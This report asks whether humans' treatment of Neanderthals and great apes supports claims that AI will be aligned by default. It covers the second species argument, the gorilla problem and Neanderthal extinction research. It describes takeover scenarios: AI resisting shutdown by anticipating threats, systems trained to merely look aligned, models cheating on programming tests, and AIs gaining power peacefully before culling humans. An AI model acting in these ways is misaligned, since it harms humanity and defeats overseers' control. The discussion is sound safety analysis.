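# What the fate of other hominins and great apes implies for alignment by default

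## The question and the species involved

Hominins are the species, living or extinct, on the human side of the split from chimpanzees and bonobos. Modern humans, *Homo sapiens*, are the only hominins left. Neanderthals, Denisovans and several other kinds of human lived at the same time as modern humans and then disappeared. The nearest relatives of hominins are the great apes, which here means only the non-human ones: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. They survive, but most of their populations are shrinking, and their future depends mainly on what people do.

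This history comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human. If they succeed, humans will be the weaker party, as gorillas are now in relation to humans, a situation AI researchers call the gorilla problem. Some people expect such systems to look after human interests anyway. Humans have already been the stronger party in relation to their close relatives, so it is reasonable to ask how those relatives fared and how much can be inferred from that about AI systems more capable than humans.

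"Stronger" here means more capable, or better able to achieve one's aims, whether through individual intelligence, culture, organisation or numbers. Humans are plainly more capable than gorillas in this sense. Archaeologists still dispute whether humans were more capable than Neanderthals, and in which of those respects.

### Two meanings of "alignment by default"

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what the people affected by it want or value. Alignment by default usually refers to the view that ordinary AI development produces aligned systems without a special effort to align them.

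*Alignment By Default*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out one version of the idea. He argued that a neural network trained only to predict data will probably form a compact internal representation of human values, as such networks already do for trees, and he gave this about a 70% chance. Developers then train the network on feedback about what humans want. The feedback is only a proxy for human values, but using the representation already in the network may be the easiest way to score well on it, in which case the system ends up using actual human values to do its job. This requires feedback that is good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the feedback process. Wentworth allowed that no feedback may meet both conditions, and he gave this step a 10–20% chance of working. He put the chance of the whole path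 working at about 10% in the short term and maybe half that in the long term. The failure he most expected was a system that training had optimised to look aligned.

Others have since become much more confident. By late 2025 some researchers held that alignment of this kind was already happening, since language models mostly did what their developers intended even as training grew more intense. Critics pointed to models that invent quotations and cheat on programming tests. In 2026 Harry Law argued in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* that a model acquires a disposition towards alignment from the human text it first learns from, and that later training selects from what the model has already learned.

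"Alignment by default" can also refer to a much larger claim. *Different senses of alignment by default*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected but that sorts the positions usefully, describes a "strong" version in which advanced intelligence itself brings aligned behaviour, so that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task) may even be impossible. The post lists the psychologist Steven Pinker as apparently holding this view, but does not quote him. It also notes that even if there are objective moral truths and a very intelligent system would discover and follow them, the objective good might have no place for humans.

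Only the larger claim can be checked against nature. Nobody trained *Homo sapiens* on Neanderthal preferences, and no gorilla helped select the humans who would live near it, so the fate of these species is weak evidence about whether a training process works, but it does bear on whether capability or kinship leads to care on its own. The claim to test is therefore that more capable agents come to share or protect the interests of less capable relatives without being made to. This report calls it the "default-care claim" and uses "alignment by default" only for the claim about training.

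How humans treated other hominins and great apes does not settle whether language models will be aligned by default. Law could be right about language models even if humans had wiped out every other ape on Earth, because his argument depends on the text that the models learn from. And a species that was unfailingly kind to its cousins could still produce a misaligned model if its training process rewarded the wrong thing.

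In the default-care claim, "without being made to" means without pressure from the weaker party or from a designer acting for it. A court jailing a poacher for killing a gorilla supports the claim, because humans are restraining other humans and the gorillas had no means of demanding it. But the poacher had to be restrained, which counts against any version of the claim on which every capable agent comes to care. A single extinction caused by indifference would refute the claim as an exceptionless law, so it is more worth testing as a claim about what usually happens and how much the stronger party will give up for the weaker.

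### The family tree

If kinship matters, so does how closely the species are related. To estimate when two lineages separated, geneticists count the differences between their genomes and use the mutation rate to calculate how long those differences took to build up. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) does this for the apes, using nearly complete genomes of chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla, two orangutan species and a gibbon. For the extinct hominins, *Hypothesis* (Reich, 2026) gives dates based on ancient DNA, including the genome published in *A high-coverage genome from a 200,000-year-old Denisovan* (Peyrégne and colleagues, 2025).

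| Split | Years ago | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Orangutans from the line leading to humans and the African apes | 18.2–19.6 million | Yoo and colleagues |
| Gorillas from the line leading to humans and chimpanzees | 10.6–10.9 million | Yoo and colleagues |
| Chimpanzees and bonobos from the human line | 5.5–6.3 million | Yoo and colleagues |
| Neanderthals and Denisovans, still one population, from the modern human line | 694,000–825,000 | Reich |
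| Neanderthals from Denisovans | 504,000–585,000 | Reich |

The ape dates are less settled than those narrow ranges suggest. An earlier paper from the same project, *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*, uses round figures of 17, 9 and 7 million years for the same three splits. It also dates the split between chimpanzees and bonobos to about 2.5 million years ago, and the one between Bornean and Sumatran orangutans to about 1 million. By the dates in the table, the Neanderthal line had been separate from ours for roughly a seventh to a ninth as long as the chimpanzee line has. So if relatedness produces care, Neanderthals should have been the first of these species that humans cared about.

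A 2025 reconstruction of a crushed skull from Yunxian in China led to a rival dating for the hominin branches. The team assigned the skull to the group that includes the Denisovans, and concluded that modern humans last shared an ancestor with this group about 1.32 million years ago and with Neanderthals about 1.38 million years ago, as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists reconstruct a million year old skull* reports. Modern humans would then be closer to Denisovans than to Neanderthals, as Science News' *An ancient Chinese skull might change how we see our human roots* points out. But this dating relies heavily on one skull, and the palaeoanthropologist John Hawks notes in *The problem skulls from Yunxian* that burial had badly distorted it and that it could be anywhere from 600,000 to 1.1 million years old. Across the genome as a whole, Neanderthals and Denisovans group together, and the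 genetic dates look more likely to be right.

The word "split" oversimplifies how these lineages separated. Yoo and colleagues found that, on average, 39.5% of the genome outside the sex chromosomes has an ancestry that does not match the order in which the species separated. Some stretches of human DNA, for example, are closer to a gorilla's than to a chimpanzee's. Hominin lineages also interbred long after they separated. Neanderthals got about 5% of their ancestry from the modern human line some 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. Reich suggests that Neanderthals began as a population of that line that spread into Europe with a new stone-tool technique and interbred with so many locals that its ancestry became about 95% local. He offers this as a hypothesis and uses computer simulations to show that it could have happened.

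At least six other human species existed when modern humans appeared some 300,000 years ago, according to *Inside the hunt for the other humans* (Larmer, 2025). The group of species alive around 100,000 years ago was slightly different. The dates below for Southeast Asia come from *A Late Pleistocene archaic human tooth from Gua Dagang (Trader’s Cave)* (Curnoe, Sauffi and colleagues, 2025).

- *Homo sapiens* lived mainly in Africa.
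- Neanderthals lived from western Europe to Siberia. Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026), in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains*, describe a Siberian man from about 110,000 years ago whose group probably numbered fewer than 50.
- Denisovans lived in eastern Eurasia. Apart from a handful of bones and teeth, the best evidence for them is two high-quality genomes, from a man of about 200,000 years ago and a woman of about 65,000.
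- *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, where its remains at Liang Bua cave are 100,000 to 60,000 years old. It stood about a metre tall, according to Live Science's *Our mixed-up human family*. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS gives its brain size as around 400 cubic centimetres, under a third of a modern human's, and adds that it hunted and made stone tools.
- *Homo luzonensis* lived on Luzon in the Philippines. The 13 known bones and teeth are about 67,000 years old, so its presence there 100,000 years ago is an inference.
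- *Homo erectus* was at its end. Its last known remains, from Ngandong on Java, are 117,000 to 108,000 years old.

This list is surely incomplete. Curnoe and colleagues found a tooth on Borneo that is 55,000 to 52,000 years old and does not look like a modern human's, but they do not assign it to any named species. According to Scientific American's *Why Is Homo sapiens the Sole Surviving Member of the Human Family?*, only modern humans remained by about 40,000 years ago.

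The default-care claim is about how one party treats another that it deals with, so not all of these species can be used to test it. Modern humans met both Neanderthals and Denisovans, since people alive today carry DNA from each. Curnoe and colleagues report no archaeological evidence that *H. floresiensis* or *H. luzonensis* interacted with modern humans, and no genetic trace of interbreeding. These two species may have disappeared for reasons unrelated to *H. sapiens*.

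Other hominins replaced close relatives before modern humans did. Massilani and colleagues write that Neanderthals of western descent appear to have replaced an eastern population in the Altai Mountains of Siberia some time between 110,000 and 70,000 years ago. Peyrégne and colleagues found that a later group of Denisovans also replaced an earlier one.

### What "protecting interests" could mean

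People can look at the same apes and disagree about whether humans protect them, often because they mean different things by "protect". At least four meanings are worth distinguishing.

Protection can mean sparing individuals. When hunters shoot a chimpanzee mother and a sanctuary takes in her infant, the sanctuary protects the infant but not the community it came from, which may no longer exist.

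Preserving a species can mean keeping a population alive. Zoos run breeding programmes that could preserve gorillas even if every wild one died. These programmes put the population first, so their managers will move a gorilla away from its companions if the breeding plan requires it.

Leaving a population its self-determination is a separate matter. Orangutans in Bornean forest that loggers and planters leave alone find their own food, choose their own mates and raise their young without anyone managing them. This can happen even if nobody cares about the orangutans, since a hillside too steep to be worth logging serves them as well as one that people have set aside for them. Self-determination can also conflict with sparing individuals, because leaving wild apes to themselves includes leaving them to die of diseases that a vet could treat.

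Finally, protection can mean giving weight to what members of the population want. Some research centres let a chimpanzee decide whether to enter the testing room, and end the session if it walks out. The chimpanzee's preferences then change what people do, which is not necessarily the case in a sanctuary, a zoo or an untouched forest.

Almost all the evidence about the extinct hominins concerns whether their populations lasted. If a band of modern humans once spared a wounded Neanderthal, archaeologists would have little chance of finding out. The apes provide evidence on all four, but conservationists mostly measure success by how many animals survive. Alignment, as defined above, is closest to giving weight to what people want, which is a more demanding standard than survival. An AI system that kept a few million humans healthy in a reserve, and decided how many there should be, would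 not be aligned, even though it would have done for humans what a good conservation programme does for gorillas.

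## Two opposite arguments from the same relatives

People draw opposite lessons about AI from the great apes, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk has drawn both. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates and pushed them into very small habitats, and that AI could do the same to humans. By 2023 he was planning an AI that would seek the truth about the universe, and he cited the apes as a reason for hope. He said in a television interview quoted by Man of Many that humans could hunt down every chimpanzee, but "we aspire to protect their habitats". He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would likewise find humans too interesting to wipe out.

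Humans have in fact done both things to apes. To get from there to a conclusion about AI, each argument needs further premises.

### The second species argument

Writers on AI risk call the fearful version the second species argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Humans control what happens to other species because humans are more capable.
2. AI systems will become more capable than humans.
3. So AI systems will control what happens to humans.
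4. That is likely to go badly for humans.

The claim about control follows from the two above it if capability works between AI and humans as it does between species, but the claim that things will go badly doesn't follow from any of the claims above it.

The basic worry is older than the comparison with apes. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) quotes a 1951 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and said that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

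In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He noted that only about 250,000 generations separate them from their last common ancestor. Complicated mechanisms take longer than that to evolve, so he inferred that fairly minor changes to the brain account for everything humans have achieved since. Chimpanzees are about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet their fate depends more on what humans do than on what they do themselves. Humanity's fate may one day depend on a superintelligence in the same way.

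Bostrom used chimpanzees and Neanderthals to answer people who think they could just switch off a dangerous AI. He said both had reasons to switch humanity off but failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. The remark was partly a joke, and the comparison is weaker for Neanderthals than for chimpanzees because nobody knows whether Neanderthals saw modern humans as a threat, or whether planning affected who survived.

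Russell, a computer scientist, discusses the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He defines it as the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines, as quoted in AI Impacts' 2024 wiki page *Second species argument for AI x-risk*. The idea is that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have only as much of a future as humans allow them. Russell explained the problem again in December 2025 on The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

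The name "second species" comes from the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who gave a more careful version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Ngo argued that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. Judging each claim as if the earlier ones were true, Ngo was most confident that the AIs would be much more intelligent, then that they would gain control, then that their goals would conflict with ours, and least confident that they would be agents with large-scale goals. He also noted that humans succeeded because of their relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as their intelligence.

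The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). He writes that artificial general intelligence would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and concludes, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic", but often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. If he has more time, he adds that humans could not stop superintelligent AIs if they ended up pursuing goals that conflict with human interests.

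### Dependence and harm

That addition is conditional, and the example of the apes doesn't show that the condition will be met. Depending on someone means that they have power over your fate, and harm happens when they use that power against you. A patient under anaesthetic depends completely on the surgeon and usually wakes up better off. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of humanity to a baby with a superintelligent mother also describes dependence without harm.

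The gorilla case proves only that gorillas depend on what humans decide. A government can open their forest to miners or keep the miners out, and the gorillas cannot affect the decision. Humans have harmed gorillas because they wanted farmland, timber and meat, and being more capable than gorillas does not by itself make anyone want those things. An argument from gorillas to harmful AI has to show that AI systems will want something that conflicts with what humans need.

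Bostrom, Russell and Ngo all make that case on other grounds. Bostrom argues that an AI can be intelligent, in the sense of being skilled at steering the world towards a goal, without having a goal that humans would find worthwhile. An AI told to make people smile might begin by amusing them and, once it was powerful enough, stick electrodes into their faces. Russell argues that people cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly, so a highly competent machine will pursue an objective that they did not quite mean. This problem has no counterpart in the history of the apes, because nobody gave humans an objective concerning gorillas. Ngo makes the conflict of goals a separate premise, and argues for it on the grounds that human desires are complicated and developers have inadequate tools for shaping an AI's goals.

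Someone who believes in alignment by default can therefore accept all the claims about gorillas and still reject the second species argument. They would agree that more capable AI systems could end up controlling humanity's future, but deny that ordinary training will give those systems goals that conflict with ours.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* makes a related objection from human history. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This is a fair objection to the claim that a capability gap must end in extinction, but colonial rule still did a great deal of harm. Colonised people, unlike gorillas, could also learn their rulers' languages, laws and weapons, which helped them end their dependence.

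Dependence can harm a population even when the stronger party is kind. Russell's definition mentions autonomy, and a population loses some autonomy when others decide its future, even if they decide well. It also has no protection if they change their minds.

### The hopeful argument

The argument for optimism uses the same relatives:

1. Minds that are capable enough, and know enough, come to understand and value their relatives, as the primatologist Jane Goodall did chimpanzees.
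2. AI systems will be relatives of humans.
3. So AI systems that are capable enough will value humans.

*Are We Their Chimps?* (2025), a forum post by someone who works with frontier AI, explains how this might happen. Given enough knowledge, a capable system would see humans as its precursor and identify with them somewhat as humans identify with chimpanzees. The memories it shared with people through conversation would strengthen this identification. The author believes that intelligent systems also develop an instinct for self-preservation, which a system that identifies with humans would extend to them. People would still have to design such systems well, and the author denies that alignment solves itself. But the benevolence would emerge from capability and knowledge, without anyone specifying it.

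In the replies, one commenter remarked that chimpanzees do not have many rights, and the author answered that Goodall, "a sufficiently capable intelligent system", had worked tirelessly on their behalf. A critic doubted that her intelligence was the reason, since top mathematicians do not consistently become conservationists. The author then said that "sufficiently capable" was relative to a task. Goodall was sufficiently capable of advocating for chimpanzees' rights but not of securing them at scale and permanently, and a top mathematician is sufficiently capable of advancing mathematics but not of conserving the environment.

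If being capable of benevolence includes being inclined towards it, this defence makes capable minds benevolent by definition, and we still have to ask whether a superintelligence will be "capable" in that sense. If capability just means the power to achieve one's aims, Goodall differed from the mathematicians in her aims and did not have more capability. The concession that she could not secure chimpanzees' rights also matters for AI, because one mind that cares does not protect the weaker party if more powerful minds do not care.

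The author had a better answer when the critic pointed out that most highly intelligent people care little about chimpanzee rights. The author replied that people have limited attention and must choose what to value, while a superintelligence would have room to value much more. Limited attention probably does explain some human neglect. But another commenter replied that people care about other things a lot more than chimpanzees, and would happily trade away the animals' well-being, numbers and self-determination to get them. More attention does not remove that kind of conflict, because a field of oil palms cannot also be orangutan forest. There is a separate dispute about whether even slight kindness would be enough from a party with resources to spare.

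Several replies questioned whether identifying with humans leads to protecting them. Humans identify with one another and want to survive, yet they still kill one another. One commenter concluded that identification is both unnecessary and insufficient, since an AI could see humans as separate beings and value them anyway. Another asked how much of human benevolence comes from intelligence and how much from drives that evolution selected. It is also unclear how closely related to humans an AI would be. Humans share 98% of their DNA with chimpanzees, a figure cited in the discussion, but nobody knows what share of a superintelligence's training data and design will come from humans, since AI systems may generate much of the data.

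A reader asked whether the chimpanzees were an illustration or a case to generalise from, and the author said they were an illustration. If so, the poor treatment of chimpanzees does not refute the post, and Goodall does not support it either.

### Neanderthals and the cost of violence

A stronger party might also leave a weaker one alone without caring about it, because attacking isn't worthwhile. Carlsmith (2024) pointed out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments assume some AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If an attempt could well fail, an AI has to weigh what it would lose by failing and how much better success would be than its best peaceful option.

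Matthew Barnett, who worries less about AI takeover than most effective altruists do, took this further in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum on 25 July 2024. He argued that an AI that cared only about paperclips could lawfully sell its labour and buy a huge number of them, whereas war would be more wasteful and riskier, and everyone whose goals it threatened, including other AIs, would fight back. He also doubted that AIs would unite against humans, and expected any war to have both on each side. If sharing a world with powerful agents who have different values led to violent takeover, he said, history would contain far more attempts than it does. He gave himself as an example, since he fully shares values with almost no one and the rest of the world has not disempowered him.

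Erich Grunewald replied the same day that all of this also applied to modern humans and Neanderthals. Violence harmed modern humans too, Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided the risks. No single human was in charge, and humans probably often fought each other. Neanderthals went extinct anyway, and Grunewald thought this was largely because of what modern humans did. He saw two parallels with AI. If alignment is very hard, AIs might compete with humans for resources that humans need. AIs might also far outnumber humans and multiply faster. He did not think the analogy was perfect or conclusive.

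Barnett answered by separating two claims. The first, which he thought was clearly true, is that when two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence. The second is that the more intelligent population by default develops goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share values. He had meant to argue against the second claim, and one extinction does not establish it. He also thought the evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent was rather weak, and he suggested that humanity's best long-run hope might be to merge with AI.

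I would not treat "sometimes" as a trivial result, and Barnett did not either: he agreed that AI is risky.

His distinction also applies to the hopeful argument. Goodall shows that a capable mind sometimes values its relatives, but the default-care claim is that capable minds usually do.

A standard model of animal conflict helps to show when the cost of fighting restrains anyone. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post about intelligence and dominance, brought up the hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why many animals fight only in limited ways. In its usual form, two animals want a resource worth V. Hawks always fight for it, while doves share it with other doves and give way to hawks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning and the loser suffers an injury costing C. The average payoffs are:

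| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

If the harm from an injury (C) exceeds the value of the resource (V), the population settles at a hawk share of V/C, where hawks and doves do equally well. With V at 2 and C at 10, a fifth of the animals are hawks. If C falls below V, hawks always do better than doves, and the doves disappear.

So the damage an opponent can do holds the hawks back. The model gives both sides an even chance of winning, but a much stronger party would win almost every fight and rarely get hurt, so the losses that Barnett's argument relies on would shrink. His argument is most convincing while humans, or other AIs with a reason to side with them, can still inflict heavy losses on an attacker.

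The Neanderthals are an imperfect test of that argument. If modern humans simply took the best hunting grounds and had more surviving children, Neanderthals could have died out with very little fighting, and what either side stood to lose by fighting would have made no difference. Barnett also assumes a working legal system in which an AI can own property and enforce contracts. As far as anyone knows, modern humans and Neanderthals shared nothing like it.

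Peaceful competition may also be unsafe for the weaker party. In the same discussion, Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined AI systems that gain power without violence and then conclude that humans use too many resources. In his scenario, the systems reduce human rights by legitimate means, cull the population and leave a small remnant in something like a nature reserve. Humans become dependent before the harm begins, and by then they can no longer prevent it.

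### Whether capability explains human control

The second species argument also assumes that humans control other species because they are more capable. AI Impacts objects that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not clearly dominate them, and that calculators are better at sums than any human but do not dominate anyone. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which sometimes kill them, and do not radically reshape their environment for their own purposes. Only humans have used intelligence to gain control over nearly everything else, so the claim that more intelligent animals control less intelligent ones rests on a single case.

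Culture may explain that case better than individual intelligence. One commenter on the post summarised Joseph Henrich's argument in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans pulled ahead because they learn from one another and build up knowledge over generations. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans on some tasks. European explorers often died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived comfortably, because the explorers lacked the locals' knowledge. Some small, isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats.

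This objection is weaker than it seems, because capability, as defined earlier, already includes culture and organisation, so humans are still more capable than gorillas. But it does raise the standard for AI. To stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas, AI systems would have to outdo humanity's accumulated knowledge and cooperation, not just one clever person. One commenter thought this ruled the comparison out, because a species either accumulates culture or it doesn't, so AI's only advantage would be speed. But speed could matter a great deal. Another commenter noted that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while an AI might copy itself in seconds or minutes. A third compared the human position to being awake for one day a month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expected that a person living that way would be overwhelmed within a few of those days.

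Culture also played a different role in the fate of the Neanderthals than in that of the apes. The last Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago, long before farming began about 12,000 years ago, and cities and writing came later still. Modern humans therefore outlasted the Neanderthals without most of what now lets people decide whether gorillas survive.

### Four questions of fact

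Both arguments turn on the same four questions.

1. Were the relatives less capable? The great apes plainly are. If Neanderthals were not, their disappearance tells us little about how a more capable party treats a less capable one.
2. What happened to them? A population can die out, shrink, recover under protection or disappear into another through interbreeding, and these outcomes favour different arguments.
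3. Why did it happen? A population that died out because the climate changed is not evidence of human hostility, and one that survived on land nobody wanted is not evidence of human care.
4. Does the relation carry over to AI? People train AI systems, whereas neither Neanderthals nor gorillas trained humans.

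## How Neanderthals, Denisovans and other hominins disappeared

Neanderthals had lived in Europe and western Asia for nearly 400,000 years when they disappeared. Modern humans had spread into Europe only a few thousand years earlier, which makes them an obvious possible cause. But Neanderthals may also have died out because their population was small or because the climate was unstable at the time, and modern humans could have taken over their land without attacking them. Only some of these explanations are relevant to how a stronger party treats a weaker one.

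### Dates and overlap

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) dates the end of the Neanderthals to around 40,000 years ago. Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals* describes them as effectively extinct by 34,000 years ago, and some Neanderthal bones do have radiocarbon dates later than 40,000 years ago. Those later dates are probably wrong, because bone this old has so little radiocarbon left that a trace of modern carbon makes it look thousands of years younger. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bone from Goyet cave in Belgium that was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago but was probably contaminated by varnish. Its mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited only from the mother, is identical to that of another Goyet bone dated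 to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago.

*Mapping Interactions of Homo neanderthalensis and Homo sapiens* describes fossils from Apidima Cave in Greece that suggest *Homo sapiens* reached Europe more than 200,000 years ago. If so, those first arrivals did not displace the Neanderthals, who lived in Europe for at least another 150,000 years. The lasting expansion out of Africa began about 60,000 years ago, and modern humans were in northwestern Europe by around 47,000 years ago.

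The two species therefore shared the continent for up to 7,000 years, but not every region of it. In Belgium, the dates of bone tools suggest that the last Neanderthals had disappeared before modern humans arrived. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe was affected by herbivore carrying capacity* (Vidal-Cordasco, Terlato and colleagues, 2023) found that the two coexisted for a long time where plant growth was high and stable, but that Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or just afterwards where it was low or unstable. We know that some groups met because four of the earliest modern humans in Europe with sequenced genomes had Neanderthal ancestors only four to ten generations back.

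Researchers know much less about the other hominins. Nobody knows when or why the last Denisovans died. The youngest known Denisovan bone, a rib from Baishiya Karst Cave on the Tibetan Plateau, is between 48,000 and 32,000 years old. On Flores, the last known bones of *Homo floresiensis* are about 60,000 years old, and stone tools that archaeologists attribute to the species continue until about 50,000 years ago. Modern humans were moving into the region at roughly this time and could have contributed to the disappearance of *Homo floresiensis* or *Homo luzonensis*, but there is no evidence that they did.

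*Homo erectus* is the hominin most likely to have disappeared for reasons unrelated to modern humans, since its last known remains are more than 40,000 years older than the main modern human expansion out of Africa. This is not quite certain, because the youngest known fossil of a species almost never comes from its last member. Where only a few bones have been found, as on Luzon, the species could have survived for tens of thousands of years after the youngest of them.

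That leaves the Neanderthals as the only extinct hominins with enough evidence for a serious argument about causes.

### Small numbers and bad luck

Neanderthals were rare long before modern humans arrived. Genetic studies put their effective population size at no more than 3,000 to 3,900 for most of their history. Effective population size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation to chance at the same rate as the real one. The actual number of Neanderthals was probably higher, perhaps between 5,000 and 70,000.

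In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues asked whether such a population could have died out without competitors or a change in climate. They gave their simulated Neanderthals the birth rates of recent hunter-gatherers and a death rate close to theirs, so nothing in the model made Neanderthals inferior to modern humans. They calculated from survival and births at each age that this population would grow by 0.8% a year if nothing held it back. They then tracked every individual's birth, breeding and death year by year in VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. They started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people and simulated 10,000 years ten times for each setting.

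Vaesen and colleagues looked first at inbreeding, which is harmful because a child of related parents is more likely to inherit two copies of the same damaging gene variant. Geneticists express the danger as the number of "lethal equivalents" a person carries, and estimates for living people run from 0.58 to 3.2. Within that range, only the simulated populations that started with 50 people were at risk of extinction. Even if modern humans had split the Neanderthals into a hundred isolated bands of 50, inbreeding would have had to wipe out every band, and it wiped out a population of that size in about one in ten simulations. They concluded that inbreeding alone is unlikely to have caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

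Allee effects were much more dangerous. These are the difficulties that come with being few, such as finding a mate or having enough people for a hunt. The team modelled only the effect on breeding:

E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

E is the share of women who give birth in a year, p₀ is the share who would do so in a large population, N is the number of people, and A sets the strength of the effect. With p₀ at one third, women have a child every three years. For a population of 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction once A reached 301, which lowers the share of women giving birth to about a quarter, or one child every four years. When A was 200, or one child every 3.6 years, at least one run in ten ended in extinction, and the runs differed only by chance. Average birth intervals in recent hunter-gatherer groups range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the simulated Neanderthals died out at ordinary rates of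 reproduction.

Nobody has measured A for Neanderthals or for living people, but the model shows that a population that grows by 0.8% a year when all goes well will start shrinking if the gap between births becomes only slightly longer. The same would have been true of modern humans in small groups, and several of the earliest modern humans in Europe with sequenced genomes belonged to populations that left little or no ancestry in people today.

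Bad luck is hard to accept as a complete explanation because Neanderthals had lasted so long. A population with a one-in-ten chance of dying out in any 10,000 years has a less than 2% chance of surviving 390,000 years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a scattered population can keep losing local groups for a very long time before a run of bad luck wipes them all out. That is possible, but it makes it a coincidence that the run came within a few thousand years of the arrival of modern humans.

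They also suggest an explanation that doesn't rely on coincidence. Modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another, leaving each group smaller and more vulnerable to chance events. Modern humans would then have hastened the extinction without competing for anything. In a 2021 survey of specialists, Vaesen and two co-authors found that the most widely accepted main cause was demography, meaning small populations and their consequences. That view is compatible with modern humans having made those populations smaller.

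### Inbreeding in the last Neanderthals

The idea that Neanderthals were dying of inbreeding came largely from the DNA of two Neanderthals from the Altai, in Siberia. Both had long stretches of DNA in which the copies from each parent were identical, which happens when the parents are close relatives. But the Altai lies at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range, and conditions there may have been unusual.

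Bossoms Mesa and colleagues obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, all of whom lived within the last 52,500 years or so. One woman from Goyet, who lived about 45,000 years ago, yielded the fifth high-quality Neanderthal genome. Like a Neanderthal who lived at about the same time at Vindija in Croatia, she had no excess of the long identical stretches. Several of the 15 bones and teeth with DNA clean enough to compare came from the same person, but the team found no close relatives among the individuals. The groups in this region must have been fairly large or in regular contact with others.

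The team also tested whether Neanderthals' genetic load, their burden of harmful mutations, grew over time, as it has in some other species approaching extinction. It found no significant difference between early and late Neanderthals on any of three measures. The late Neanderthals also didn't have less genetic variation overall.

These results are good evidence against a slow genetic decline, but they have limits. The test for close-kin mating in this region depends on a single high-quality genome. Two of the three comparisons of genetic load were fairly close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.08 and 0.096), and with so few good genomes, a modest increase would be easy to miss. A constant genetic burden could also have mattered. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that inbreeding had left Neanderthals with at least 40% lower fitness than modern humans on average. A population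 could carry such a handicap for hundreds of thousands of years and suffer for it only when healthier competitors arrived.

Mediavilla (2026), in *New DNA study of Neanderthals bolsters suspicions of human-driven extinction*, treats the findings as strengthening the case that modern humans caused the extinction. The findings support that case only by weakening one alternative explanation, since none of the 27 Neanderthals provides evidence of what modern humans did.

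### An earlier collapse and recovery

Neanderthals had nearly disappeared once before. Fotiadou and colleagues added ten mitochondrial genomes to 49 published by other teams, and found that 20 of the 22 late Neanderthals belonged to a single maternal lineage that stretched from Spain to the Caucasus. It began to branch about 65,000 years ago, probably in southwestern France. Earlier European Neanderthals had belonged to several older lineages, almost all of which had vanished.

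The archaeology fits this picture. From about 80,000 years ago, Neanderthal sites became concentrated in a smaller area, and between 70,000 and 60,000 years ago they were densest in southern France. This period was cold and dry, and the team estimates that the area with a climate suitable for Neanderthals was smaller then than at any other time before their final disappearance. Afterwards the sites spread across Europe again. The simplest explanation is that Neanderthals elsewhere died out or nearly did, and that descendants of the survivors in France resettled those areas.

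In the second collapse, the effective size of the Neanderthal population began to fall sharply about 44,500 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. This estimate is rough because it comes from mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited as a single unit and traces only the maternal line. Neanderthals recovered from the first collapse, when they had Europe to themselves, but not from the second, when modern humans were already there.

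### Climate

That comparison would mean less if the second cold period had been much worse than the first, and the climate did deteriorate around the time Neanderthals disappeared. According to *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (Rueda, 2026), a Spanish report on recent simulations, the productivity of European ecosystems dropped markedly between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago. Plants grew less, and herds became more scattered. Fotiadou and colleagues also note that the area with a suitable climate for Neanderthals was smallest at the very end of their existence.

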